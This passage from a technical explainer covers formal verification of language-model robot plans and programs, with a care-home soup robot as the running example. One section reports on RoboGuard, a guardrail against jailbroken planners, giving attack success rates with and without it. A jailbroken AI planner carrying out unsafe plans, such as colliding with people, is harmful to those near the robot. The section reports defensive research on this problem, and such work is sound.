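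They also tested back-translation, in which one model turns the formula into English without seeing the instruction, and another judges whether the English matches the instruction. The researchers measured how often a check rates a wrong formula below a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On STL, back-translation scored 0.634 and five repeated translations scored 0.655. Averaging three kinds of judge scored only 0.656, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Combining back-translation with repeated translation scored 0.706, because the two methods fail on different formulas.

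The nurse's sentence shows why back-translation misses some errors. The sharing clause might come back as "The robot is never in the corridor with a person", which a judge could easily accept as a paraphrase. The entry clause might come back as "The robot never enters the corridor while a person is there", which is as ambiguous as the original.

Wang and colleagues use the combined score to decide when the system should return no formula. They set the threshold so that the system accepts a wrong formula for at most 10% of all instructions on average. On STL, it accepted 34.7% of its translations. Because the 10% is a share of all instructions, including refused ones, nearly 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong if the system reaches that limit. A care home should look at the error rate among accepted formulas, because the robot acts only on those.

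### ConformalNL2LTL and when to ask for help

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can ask for help when it is uncertain. The system builds a formula one symbol at a time, and at each step it asks a language model the same question ten times. It uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of the model's confidence.

Calibration determines how high that frequency must be. The researchers took 200 instructions with known correct formulas and had two language models answer the question at every step. For each instruction, they found the lowest frequency F with which either model produced a correct symbol, and recorded 1 − F as the score. If that lowest frequency was three answers in ten, the instruction scored 0.7. For a target success rate of 95%, they used the 191st smallest score, q, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191. When the system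 translates a new instruction, it keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − q.

Suppose that q is 0.7 and that the formula so far is just G. Seven of the model's ten answers are an opening bracket, which leads to the entry clause, and three are ¬, which leads to the sharing clause. Both shares meet the minimum of 1 − q, or 0.3, so the system consults the second model and keeps only the answers that pass for both models. If more than one remains, it asks the nurse to choose, and if the right one is missing, the nurse stops the translation. If q were 0.6, the minimum would be 0.4, and the system would drop ¬ immediately without showing the nurse the sharing clause.

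The guarantee depends on how the new instruction's score ranks against the scores of the 200 calibration instructions. If the new instruction comes from the same source as those 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places, so the chance that it is among the lowest 191 is 191/201, or just over 95%. When it is among the lowest 191, the right symbol passes at every step, and either the system or the user selects it. The guarantee is an average over many instructions, and it assumes that the user always picks the right symbol from those offered.

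The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 on delivery and transport instructions like those in the calibration set. They then tested it without recalibrating on other kinds of instructions, such as sending messages, greeting people and exploring.

| Target success rate | Success on similar instructions | Similar instructions that needed the user | Success on other kinds | Other kinds that needed the user |
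|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The small shortfalls in the second column are normal for a test of this size. Always taking the first model's most frequent answer gave 87.4% on a separate sample of similar instructions. The second model mainly saves the user's time. Without it, the system needed the user's help with 30% to 36.5% of instructions.

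The rank argument no longer applies to the other kinds of instruction, because nothing guarantees that their scores are comparable with the old ones. The system failed on roughly a fifth of these instructions but seldom asked for help, so a lack of questions does not mean that the translations are right. A care home would have to calibrate the system on instructions from its own staff, and recalibrate it when the robot gets a new job.

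The guarantee also depends on who wrote the calibration formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss an instruction with two readings. They marked the reading they had in mind as correct and the other as wrong, and they warn that performance may suffer if the eventual user interprets such instructions differently. If an engineer at the care home calibrates the system with entry clauses, a nurse who means the sharing clause may well get an entry clause, which the system will record as a success.

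### Whether people can judge a formula

In ConformalNL2LTL, the nurse might have to choose between an opening bracket and a negation sign. Other systems would show her the complete formula for approval. Experiments suggest that neither method is a reliable safeguard.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for one team's plans. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no such plan existed. They were right 45% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a safety check most needs to catch.

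Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the specification in English did not significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred it. The task was harder than checking a single corridor clause because participants had to consider every possible plan, but it resembles what an engineer does when approving a robot's rules.

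In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had already learned LTL. A class of 57 students got 47% of their answers wrong when writing formulas from English sentences, and 23% when explaining formulas in English. For 29 researchers, the error rates were 28% and 15%. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G, as in the last formula of the table above.

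Some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable readings that the researchers had not intended. The researchers meant "Blue will turn on" to be true if a blue light is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula that requires the light to be off first and then come on. "Enter the corridor" could likewise describe a state (being in the corridor) or a change of state (moving into it from outside), and training in logic does not remove this ambiguity.

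Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether one is valid, and showing them example runs. Both ideas should reduce people's tendency to approve the specifications they are shown, and both fit well with using traces that satisfy one formula but violate another.

### What to ask the nurse

Somebody has to ask the speaker what they meant, because no program can work that out from the words alone. If two nurses say the same sentence, and one means the entry clause and the other the sharing clause, a program that receives only the sentence cannot reliably give both the right formula. A better language model has the same problem. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark that appeared with conflicting reference formulas, and no single formula can match both. Extra context, such as the nurse's answer to an earlier question,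 can settle the matter, but a person has to supply it.

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks such questions before it writes the final formula. The system distinguishes vagueness, where the instruction lacks a necessary detail, from ambiguity, where it has several readings. "Bring the soup soon" is vague, so the system would ask how soon. For an ambiguous instruction, it generates several formulas, translates them back into words, and asks about the part where they differ. It detected these problems with an average accuracy of 90.9%, and it asks no question when it misses one. Human evaluators judged that it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

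Even a good question does not guarantee a correct formula. In the paper's own example, one signal must decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds after another exceeds 0.2. The system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when the second signal first exceeds 0.2. But the final formula is

F[10, 150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30](x₂ < 0.5)

Here the 30 seconds begin at time zero, and "decrease by 0.5" has become "stay below 0.5". The system therefore has to repeat the earlier checks after the user answers, ideally with a trace that tests the answer itself.

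For the soup robot, the most useful question to ask the nurse comes from the first trace in this section: "If somebody walks into the corridor while the robot is already there, has it broken your rule?" If she says no, she does not mean the sharing clause, and the entry clause fits. If she says yes, she wants at least the sharing clause, which no robot can guarantee while also delivering the soup. The home could then keep people out of the corridor during deliveries, for instance by closing a door, or accept a weaker rule such as G((c ∧ p) → X s), where s means the robot is standing still.

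## Checking a plan before the robot moves

Suppose the nurse has answered that a person who walks in behind the robot does not break her rule. The specification is then the entry clause, G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c), together with the delivery, F(r ∧ h). The language model proposes this plan:

1. go to the kitchen
2. pick up the soup
3. go to the corridor
4. go to room 4

The plan has only four actions, so a careful reader can see what is wrong. A model checker finds the fault automatically by searching every run the plan can produce, and it also works on plans too long to check by eye.

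### Searching every run

The search needs an environment model with a finite number of states. The robot is in one of four places, it either holds the soup or doesn't, and the detector either reports a person or doesn't, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The model also lists which states can follow each state. "Go to" takes the robot to a neighbouring place in one step. "Pick up the soup" makes h true if the robot is in the kitchen. People can come and go at any time, so p may be true or false after any step. Logicians call such a model, together with its starting states and the propositions true in each state, a Kripke structure.

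The checker then turns the clause into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace one state at a time and recognizes violations. This automaton is always in one of three conditions:

| Current condition | If the next state is in the corridor | If it is outside and p is true | If it is outside and p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Warned | Clear |
| Warned | Violated | Warned | Clear |
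| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

"Warned" means that the robot was outside the corridor when the detector reported somebody, so the next state must not be in the corridor.

Next, the checker runs the model and the automaton side by side. Pairing 16 states with three conditions gives at most 48 combinations, known as the product. The checker also records how far the robot has got in the plan, because this determines the next action. Starting at the dock, it follows every step that the plan and the model allow and looks for a combination in which the condition is "violated". It soon finds one:

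| Action | State | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | { } | Clear |
| Go to the kitchen | {k} | Clear |
| Pick up the soup | {k, h, p} | Warned |
| Go to the corridor | {c, h, p} | Violated |

The middle column shows the counterexample. A person steps into the corridor while the robot is picking up the soup, and the robot then enters it because its plan has no alternative.

Suppose the plan has an extra action before the third, in which the robot waits in the kitchen until p is false. The robot can then leave the kitchen only from a state the automaton classifies as "clear", so no path leads to a violation. The search ends after ten combinations, because p can be true or false in each of five situations: at the dock, in the kitchen without the soup, in the kitchen with it, in the corridor and in room 4. These ten cover an unlimited number of runs, since waiting longer only repeats the same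 combinations.

Checking the delivery requirement takes a different search, because no finite trace can violate F(r ∧ h). An endless run through a finite model must eventually revisit a state, so the checker looks for a loop that the robot can reach and repeat without delivering the soup. In the waiting plan, the state {k, h, p} can repeat forever after the robot picks up the soup. The plan therefore passes the safety clause but fails the delivery requirement, unless the engineer adds the assumption GF ¬p, which rules out this loop.

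Both results depend on the environment model, which assumes that every action succeeds in one step, that the robot stays put while it waits, and that the robot's reading is still current when it moves. In real programs, time passes between the reading and the move, which the next section covers. If the engineer had forgotten about people and fixed p as false, the original four-step plan would have passed. If the model allowed the robot to fail to pick up the bowl, the waiting plan would still satisfy the clause, but the robot might arrive without it.

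### Sending the counterexample back

The simplest way to use a checker is to let the language model finish a plan, check it, and request another if it fails. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes such a system, in which the user first confirms the rules and how strictly each one applies. The system translates the plan into the language of a model checker called PRISM and reports any broken rules to both the user and the language model. A language model that received the counterexample above would probably add the missing wait.

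In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin automate planning and checking for farm robots. One language model writes the plan, and a fixed converter turns it into input for the model checker SPIN. A second language model writes an LTL formula from the same instruction without seeing the plan. A third, from a different company, judges whether sample traces that satisfy the formula match the instruction. If they don't, the second model writes a new formula. Once a formula passes, SPIN checks the plan against it, and any violation goes back to the first model.

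The experiment used 14 instructions, each containing 6 to 19 tasks, and ran each instruction five times. The system produced a correct plan in 63 of the 70 attempts. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10. One of the two instructions with the worst results was to take samples in the north, centre and east of an orchard, without specifying which trees. The system succeeded on that instruction in two of five attempts.

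When a plan violates a formula that a language model wrote, either the plan or the formula could be wrong. Zuzuárregui and Carpin assume the formula is wrong until the third model accepts it, and then assume the plan is wrong. If the third model accepts a bad formula, the system will use its retries to change a good plan. The models that write the plan and the formula can compare only the number of tasks in their versions, because sharing more information biased the results. But both are Claude Sonnet 4, so they may well misread an instruction in the same way.

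The check also missed a hazard. A farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The language models had the field's dimensions, yet the plan would have taken the robot over the boundary. The formula used in the check came only from the farmer's words, and nobody had added a standing requirement to stay inside the field. The paper reports success in all five attempts at what appears to be the same instruction.

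Adding one would have taken some care, because the system accepts only co-safe formulas, those that a finite trace can satisfy once and for all. This rules out G. An engineer can get part of the way by requiring a rule to hold until the job is done. For the soup robot, this gives

(c ∨ ¬p ∨ X ¬c) U (r ∧ h)

The part before U is the entry clause without its G, written with "or" instead of an arrow. But the rule stops applying once the soup arrives, so the robot could drive back through an occupied corridor.

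### Who writes the environment model

Zuzuárregui and Carpin use an ordinary program to translate the plan into SPIN's input. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used a language model for this step instead. The language model had to turn a plain English description into the variables, the starting state, the preconditions and effects of each action, the order of the actions, and the goal as an LTL formula. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan was valid. The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark for planning and reasoning about change.

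GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3%, which combines precision (99.4% of the plans declared valid were valid) and recall (93.3% of the valid plans were recognized). This excludes the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV could not parse GPT-5's output. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it scored 99.65%, left no case undecided and took a third of the time. If undecided cases count as failures, checking with NuSMV gave the right answer for about 89% of the plans, compared with 99.6% for asking GPT-5 directly.

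Formal checking is meant to make up for this, but its guarantee covers only the formal models that GPT-5 wrote. Ramani and colleagues did not systematically assess whether these models had the right meaning, and they mention some that passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. For the soup robot, a language model could easily write an environment model in which nobody ever enters the corridor. NuSMV would then correctly prove that the four-step plan is safe in that model.

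An engineer should therefore write the environment model once, test it against the real robot and reuse it for every instruction. The language model then supplies only the plan, which an ordinary program can translate.

### Restricting the choices during planning

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) prevents the language model from writing a plan that violates the formula. The system converts the formula into an automaton and tracks its state as the model writes the plan. Each time the model proposes an action, the system checks which state the automaton would enter. If the formula can't be satisfied from that state, the system sets the action's probability to zero, rescales the other probabilities and lets the model choose again.

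Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the soup and the detector reports a person. The model gives "go to the corridor" a probability of 0.8, "wait" 0.15 and "go to the dock" 0.05. The automaton rules out the corridor, so "wait" rises to 0.75 and "go to the dock" to 0.25.

The example works only if the model chooses each action when the robot is ready to carry it out. SELP instead writes the whole plan before the robot moves and assumes that every action has a single known outcome. If p can change at any step, no fixed list of actions through the corridor is safe, and the restriction would eventually rule out every useful action.

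Wu and colleagues tested SELP on a simulated drone that had to visit rooms in a building and a simulated arm that had to sort blocks into boxes. Each task came with one to five constraints, such as visiting the green room before the yellow one. The tests also included Safety Chip, an earlier system that checks each action and asks GPT-4 for another if the action fails the check, and a brute-force search that takes its plans directly from the automaton. A plan counted as "safe" if it satisfied the whole specification.

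| Method | Safe plans, drone | Planning time, drone | Safe plans, arm | Planning time, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Brute-force search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without training on plans | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Part of SELP's lead comes from training. Wu and colleagues trained its small model, Llama 2 7B, on tens of thousands of good plans. Without that training, SELP did worse than Safety Chip on the drone tasks, but it did better on the arm tasks and was several times faster on both. With neither the training nor the restriction, Llama 2 7B produced safe plans only 5.2% of the time for the drone and 3.0% for the arm. The training alone raised these figures to 80.8% and 69.6%, and the restriction alone raised them to 77.8%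 and 81.4%.

SELP falls short of 100% partly because some formulas are wrong. It translates each instruction 200 times, groups the formulas that are logically equivalent and keeps the largest group. This voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the arm. Wu and colleagues argue that voting gives high confidence whenever a model is right more than half the time, but their argument again assumes that errors are independent.

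The automaton also doesn't represent what the robot can physically do. If the formula requires the soup to reach room 4, the automaton will accept "go to room 4" as the first action, even though the robot has no soup and room 4 is not next to the dock. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that instead restricts a language model to actions whose preconditions currently hold. A care-home robot would need both this restriction and the automaton.

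### Deriving the plan from the formula

In LIMP, a system by Quartey and colleagues, the language model only translates the instruction into a formula, and a conventional planner does all the planning. LIMP compiles the formula into an automaton and picks a path through it from the starting state to one in which the task is complete. It turns each step on that path into a goal on the robot's map and marks the places to avoid as obstacles, and a path planner then finds a route. The plan needs no separate model check.

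Quartey and colleagues compared LIMP with SayCan and Code as Policies, giving all three GPT-4 and the same tools. On 39 instructions that combined an order of events with detailed descriptions of objects, LIMP planned 79% correctly and the others 38%. On 25 instructions that were hard mainly because of their wording, SayCan planned 96% correctly and LIMP 76%. LIMP also assumes that the surroundings stay as they were when the robot mapped them. LIMP could treat a parked trolley in the corridor as an obstacle, but the nurse's clause is about people who come and go.

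*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) uses signal temporal logic (STL), so its planner can handle deadlines and distances. The planner looks for a timed route that satisfies the STL formula by as large a margin as possible. The language model then checks whether the resulting sequence of places fits the instruction, and revises the formula if it doesn't.

| Success with GPT-4 | House, no strict deadline | House, strict deadline | Maze with locked doors |
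|---|---|---|---|
| Language model plans, with feedback | 92.0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| AutoTAMP, no corrections | 43.5% | 42.0% | 42.7% |
| AutoTAMP, syntax corrected | 59.5% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| AutoTAMP, syntax and meaning corrected | 82.5% | 82.0% | 87.7% |

On the easy task, the language model did better on its own because translating to STL only added opportunities for error. The formal planner became worthwhile when the robot had a strict deadline or had to collect keys in the right order. The planner was also slow, and Chen and colleagues stopped any test that took more than 90 minutes. It does not directly apply to picking things up. On physical robots, they enlarged the obstacles in the planner's map because the robots did not follow the computed routes exactly. The care home's robot would need a similar margin for braking.

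A planner can spend a long time on an impossible instruction. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks feasibility before planning. It splits the instruction's STL formula into parts and computes the region of starting positions from which the robot could satisfy each part despite disturbances such as wind. If the robot is outside any of these regions, the system rejects the instruction, and a language model explains to the user which part is impossible. When the researchers asked language models directly about one infeasible mission, GPT-4o's answer was that it was feasible, and the answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 were inconclusive.

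The method can miss conflicts between parts of an instruction. Suppose the soup needs twelve minutes to cool to a safe temperature and the nurse wants it within ten minutes. Each part passes, because the robot can wait until the soup is cool and can reach room 4 within ten minutes. But no plan satisfies both. Some of the splitting rules also replace a formula with a stricter one, which can make a feasible instruction look impossible.

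Success in any of the three procedures guarantees that the plan satisfies the formula in the environment model. The procedures differ in what happens when they fail, how much computation they need and how large a problem they can handle.

Checking finished plans works with any language model, including one the home can reach only over the internet, because the checker needs only the plan. However, the loop may run out of retries without showing whether a safe plan exists. Restricting the model's choices avoids most retries but requires access to the model's probabilities. If the robot has a short menu of actions, the engineer can get the same effect by removing the forbidden ones. Deriving the plan from the formula relies least on the language model, and a complete planner can establish that no plan exists. But somebody has to model every action and object in advance, and the search may be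 slow.

Soup deliveries hardly vary, so the home should derive the plan for them from the formula. It can keep a language model and a checker for unusual instructions. Most of the comparisons above used GPT-4 or weaker models. Newer models should need fewer corrections, so checking finished plans should take less work than it did in these experiments.

### RoboGuard

In the methods described so far, somebody supplies the formula before the check begins. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, generates new safety formulas for each scene. It is also designed to handle a planner that someone has jailbroken, or manipulated into ignoring its safety training.

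An engineer gives RoboGuard a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a description of the robot's functions. While the robot runs, a protected language model called the root of trust receives the rules, the description and the robot's current map of places and objects. It never receives the user's instruction, so the instruction cannot cause it to drop a rule. For each rule, the model writes down how the rule applies to the scene and then writes an LTL constraint. RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and" to form the safety formula φ_safe.

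If a rule forbids running into residents and the map shows a person in the corridor, the protected model might write the constraint G ¬goto(corridor) for the soup robot. Once the person has left and the map is up to date, the model should no longer write this constraint.

The second stage reconciles the plan with φ_safe. It translates the planner's actions into the propositions used in φ_safe, builds an automaton from φ_safe and runs the plan through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the plan goes ahead. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the aim as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, and they adapt a method for handling conflicting specifications. However, their simplified algorithm replaces a plan that fails with φ_safe alone. For the soup plan, it would drop the delivery instead of adding a wait, and the robot could satisfy φ_safe by standing still.

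The researchers tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o as both the planner and the protected model. They used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, and worded each in ten ways. They ran every wording in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack. When a user asked directly for the harmful behaviour, the planner without RoboGuard complied only 1.25% of the time. Under the strongest attack, the planner without RoboGuard carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. With RoboGuard, the rate was 2.5% when the attacker could adapt to its responses, and 5.2% when the attacker could also see the map and the safety formulas.

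On a physical wheeled robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it, although the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%. The robot completed all ten kinds of harmless task with and without RoboGuard, but these tasks were easy, such as finding a place to sit. On the benchmark by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard blocked about a quarter of the safe commands.

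The automaton correctly enforces whatever formula it receives, so the quality of the protection depends on the protected model. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped this model from reasoning in writing before it wrote each constraint, the share of successful attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Even with the reasoning, a constraint can have the wrong meaning. In one of their examples, the model reasons that the robot must not block a doorway and so must leave it immediately. The constraint it writes is

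G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway))

In temporal logic, F means "eventually", so a robot can block a doorway for an hour and still satisfy a formula that uses F to require it to leave. RoboGuard has no step that would catch this error, because a model writes the formulas while the robot is running and nobody reviews them. The map can also be wrong. If the camera misses a resident, the protected model cannot write a constraint about that person.

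A care home could use RoboGuard's first stage to find additional constraints for each scene, but it should keep the corridor clause as a standing requirement, in the form the engineer has already checked.

### When the state space grows

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Suppose the robot serves twelve rooms instead of one, and each of the fifteen places on the floor has a detector for people. The model now has to record where the robot is, whether it is holding a bowl, which rooms have had their soup and which places have people in them. That makes 15 × 2 × 2¹² × 2¹⁵ states, or about four billion.

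A finished plan makes the search much smaller. At any point in the plan, the robot's position and the rooms already served are fixed, so only the people can vary, and the corridor clause concerns only one of the fifteen detectors. A checker that ignores the other fourteen has to consider only a few combinations per action. A planner that is still looking for a plan can't narrow the search this way, which helps explain why the brute-force search in the SELP experiments reached its 300-second limit on 15% of the drone tasks and 26% of the arm tasks.

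Long formulas also make plans harder to check, because their automata can be very large. The automaton for the corridor clause has three states, but those for SELP's drone tasks averaged 354 states and about 21,000 transitions. Dantas and colleagues list scalability among the main open problems in verifying plans made by language-model agents.

The language model may reach its limits before the checker does. The instructions that Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested had at most 19 tasks. Farmers also asked for jobs with more than 20 tasks, which strained the limit on how much text the language model could handle at once. Syntax errors became more common as the number of tasks grew. Splitting long jobs into shorter ones solved this, but a rule that spans the whole job, such as a limit on how long soup may stand before the last delivery, must then be checked separately.

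Another way to keep the search manageable is to limit the number of steps. In bounded model checking, the engineer chooses a number k and asks a solver whether this formula can be true:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Violation(s₀, …, sₖ)

Init requires s₀ to be a starting state, Trans requires each state to be a permitted successor of the one before, and Violation requires the trace to break the specification. If the solver finds values that satisfy all these constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it finds none, the plan is safe for k steps. With k = 3, the solver would find the fault in the original soup plan.

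The same technique can cover many surroundings at once. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues check a drone's fixed mission without knowing where the obstacles and no-fly zones will be. They limit the number of obstacles and zones and let the solver choose the layout. Because the model includes positions in space and battery charge, they use an SMT solver, which can handle numerical constraints. A single query checks whether any permitted layout, together with any flight the mission allows in it, leads to a violation. If the solver finds a violation, it returns a specific layout and flight path that engineers can reproduce in a simulator. Otherwise, the check has ruled out violations in every layout within these limits.

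The care home could run the same check for laundry trolleys, asking whether the robot could hit one or run out of battery within forty steps if staff left up to three of them anywhere in the corridor. If the solver showed that neither could happen, the result would cover every arrangement of up to three trolleys, but not a morning when there are four.

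## Verifying programs that a model writes for a robot

A plan for the soup is a list of four or five actions. A program can also repeat actions, choose between them, remember data, wait for a set time and use the results of the robot's own functions. A language model might write this one:

```
1   go_to("kitchen")
2   pick_up("soup")
3   while temperature() > 50:
4       wait(1)
5   clear = 0
6   while clear < 20:
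7       if person_in("corridor"):
8           clear = 0
9       else:
10          clear = clear + 1
11  go_to("corridor")
12  go_to("room 4")
```

Lines 3 and 4 let the soup cool, as the scalding rule requires. Lines 5 to 10 count camera images in which the detector finds nobody, and reset the count when it finds somebody. The robot leaves only after twenty such images in a row, which takes at least two seconds at ten images per second.

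The program still has a dangerous flaw, because the robot doesn't look again before it drives into the corridor. Suppose that the robot waits at the corridor door and `go_to` spends two seconds planning a route before it turns the wheels. A resident who walks at 1 metre per second covers two metres in that time, so the robot can drive in just after she has stepped into the corridor.

### A contract that includes the delay

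Like the six-line program in the first section, this program passes the entry clause, G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c), if the model checker treats every function call as a single step, because that leaves no state between the last image and the move.

To expose the flaw, the engineer has to describe what `go_to` does between the call and the movement. A contract does this by stating what a function may assume and what it must then guarantee. If one step lasts a tenth of a second, the contract might be:

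```
go_to(place)
    assumes:     the robot is next to the place
    guarantees:  the robot stays where it is for up to 20 steps,
                 then enters the place, whatever the detector reports
```

The checker now finds a counterexample that begins when the loop ends:

{k, h}, {k, h}, {k, h, p}, {c, h, p}

The resident appears while the robot is planning its route, and the robot enters anyway. The specification is unchanged, but the environment model now includes the delay.

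Raising the limit from 20 clear images to 100 would not help, because the robot would still ignore the detector for the last two seconds. A better repair is to split the function, so that the program calls `plan_route("corridor")` before line 5 and `start()` in place of line 11. The contract for `start()` guarantees that the robot moves within one step. Somebody then has to measure whether the real motors meet that limit.

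### From program to automaton

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automates most of this kind of check. The system parses a Python program into a tree and converts the tree to an automaton using fixed rules for each keyword. For `while`, one arrow leads into the loop body if the condition is true, another leads past the body if the condition is false, and a third leads from the end of the body back to the condition. The system combines this automaton with an environment model in which everything the robot senses can change at any step. The model checker NuSMV then searches the combination for violations.

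In one demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for a wheeled robot that had to turn right at an intersection. The safety rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), forbids the robot from sending a speed command in the step after it sees a pedestrian. Its form is almost the same as that of the corridor clause. The first program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The second program passed verification, but for the first, NuSMV returned a counterexample in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop.

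Another robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and was allowed to ask for help only if a person and the backpack were both there. In the counterexample, someone takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person without checking that the backpack is still in the room. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary tests would probably miss this case.

The method would handle the soup program poorly. Its automaton has no clock, so it would miss a delay inside `go_to`. Its propositions represent function calls and their results, but not variables such as `clear`. Without tracking `clear`, the checker has to assume that the loop might end at any time, even just after the detector reports a person, so it would raise a false alarm.

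Yang and colleagues also improve the language model by training it on programs that pass every check, which requires no human labels. For driving tasks, training on 100 examples for less than five minutes on one graphics processor raised the probability of satisfying the rules by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. On tasks for other robots, the average improvement was 30 percent. On the driving tasks, however, putting one worked example in the prompt did about as well as training, and a care home could do that without access to the model's weights.

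This training also reinforces any mistake in the rules, because the selection favours programs that satisfy the rules as written, even where the researchers meant something else. As printed, one of the three driving rules forbids the robot from stopping in the next step if it sees a stop sign but no pedestrian or car. The researchers may have meant that the robot should drive on once the way is clear.

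### Joining verified programs

Checking one long program can take far more work than checking its parts. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a theorem that a sequence of programs satisfies a safety property if each program satisfies it on its own and the handover from the last state of one program to the first state of the next never violates it.

This works for the corridor clause because the clause only compares each state with the next. Every pair of consecutive states lies either within one of the programs or at the handover, and the assumptions cover both cases.

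The theorem fails for rules that depend on more of the past. Suppose the home allows the robot to ring the bell in room 4 at most once a night. One program delivers the soup and rings once, and another collects the bowl and rings once. Each program obeys the rule, and the robot doesn't ring during the handover, so both assumptions hold, but running both programs rings the bell twice. The published proof covers only violations within each program and at the handover, whereas this violation consists of one ring from each program. An engineer can repair the method by including the number of rings so far in the state and checking the second program from every state in which the first can end.

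### Proving what a loop does

Deductive verification can handle variables such as `clear`. It builds on a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare. The engineer gives each piece of code a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. A verifier then tries to prove that whenever the code starts with the precondition true, it finishes with the postcondition true.

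Loops need an extra statement, since the verifier can't go through every possible number of repetitions. This is the loop invariant, which works like the invariants used to prove safety properties, with each pass of the loop as one step. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets the engineer write it beside the code. Let `seen` be a list with one entry per image, which is true if the detector found a person. The second loop then needs these lines:

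```
while clear < 20
  invariant 0 <= clear <= |seen|
  invariant forall i :: |seen| - clear <= i < |seen| ==> !seen[i]
```

Here `|seen|` is the length of the list, and the last line means that the most recent `clear` images show nobody. The proof has these steps:

1. Before the loop, `clear` is zero, so the invariant makes no claim about any image and is true.
2. If the next image shows a person, the program sets `clear` back to zero, and the invariant is true for the same reason.
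3. If the next image shows nobody, `clear` grows by one, and the extra image it now covers is the new one, which is clear.
4. When the loop ends, `clear` is at least 20, so the last twenty images show nobody.

Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and uses an SMT solver to search for values that would make it false. If none exist, the step is proved. The same argument would also work for a limit of 20,000 images, whereas a model checker would have to check many more states.

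Dafny normally also requires a proof that every loop ends. This loop might never end, because somebody could stand in the corridor forever, so the engineer has to declare that it may run forever. The postcondition then applies only if the loop ends.

SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language, offers similar contracts and proofs for safety-critical software. Tony Aiello of AdaCore, which develops SPARK, applies it to a rover's safety in Electronic Design's *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 4)* (2026).

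The robot can still hit the resident even though the loop in the soup program is now proved correct. The proof covers only the images up to the end of the loop, and the collision could happen in the two seconds afterwards. To rule out a collision, the engineer also needs the timed contract for `go_to`.

### A limit on every checker

No checker can determine, for every possible program, whether the robot will ever enter the corridor. Suppose that one existed, as a function `enters_corridor` that takes the text of any program and always answers correctly. Somebody could then write this program, which passes its own text to the function:

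```
if enters_corridor(this_program):
    wait()
else:
    go_to("corridor")
```

If the function returns "yes", the robot stays where it is, and if it returns "no", the robot enters the corridor. Either answer is wrong, so the function cannot exist. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to show that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do.

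The theorem doesn't prevent a proof about any particular soup program, but it does mean that a checker for a full programming language must sometimes reject a safe program or stop without an answer, as Dafny does when its solver runs out of time. The care home can avoid this by restricting the language model to a small set of commands and a few variables with limited ranges. The program then has a finite number of states, and a model checker can in principle search them all.

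Deductive verification avoids the limit by having someone supply the invariants. A language model can do this safely, because if it suggests a false invariant, the proof fails and the robot doesn't run the program. A wrong postcondition is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed even though the program is unsafe.

### How far the cost of proof has fallen

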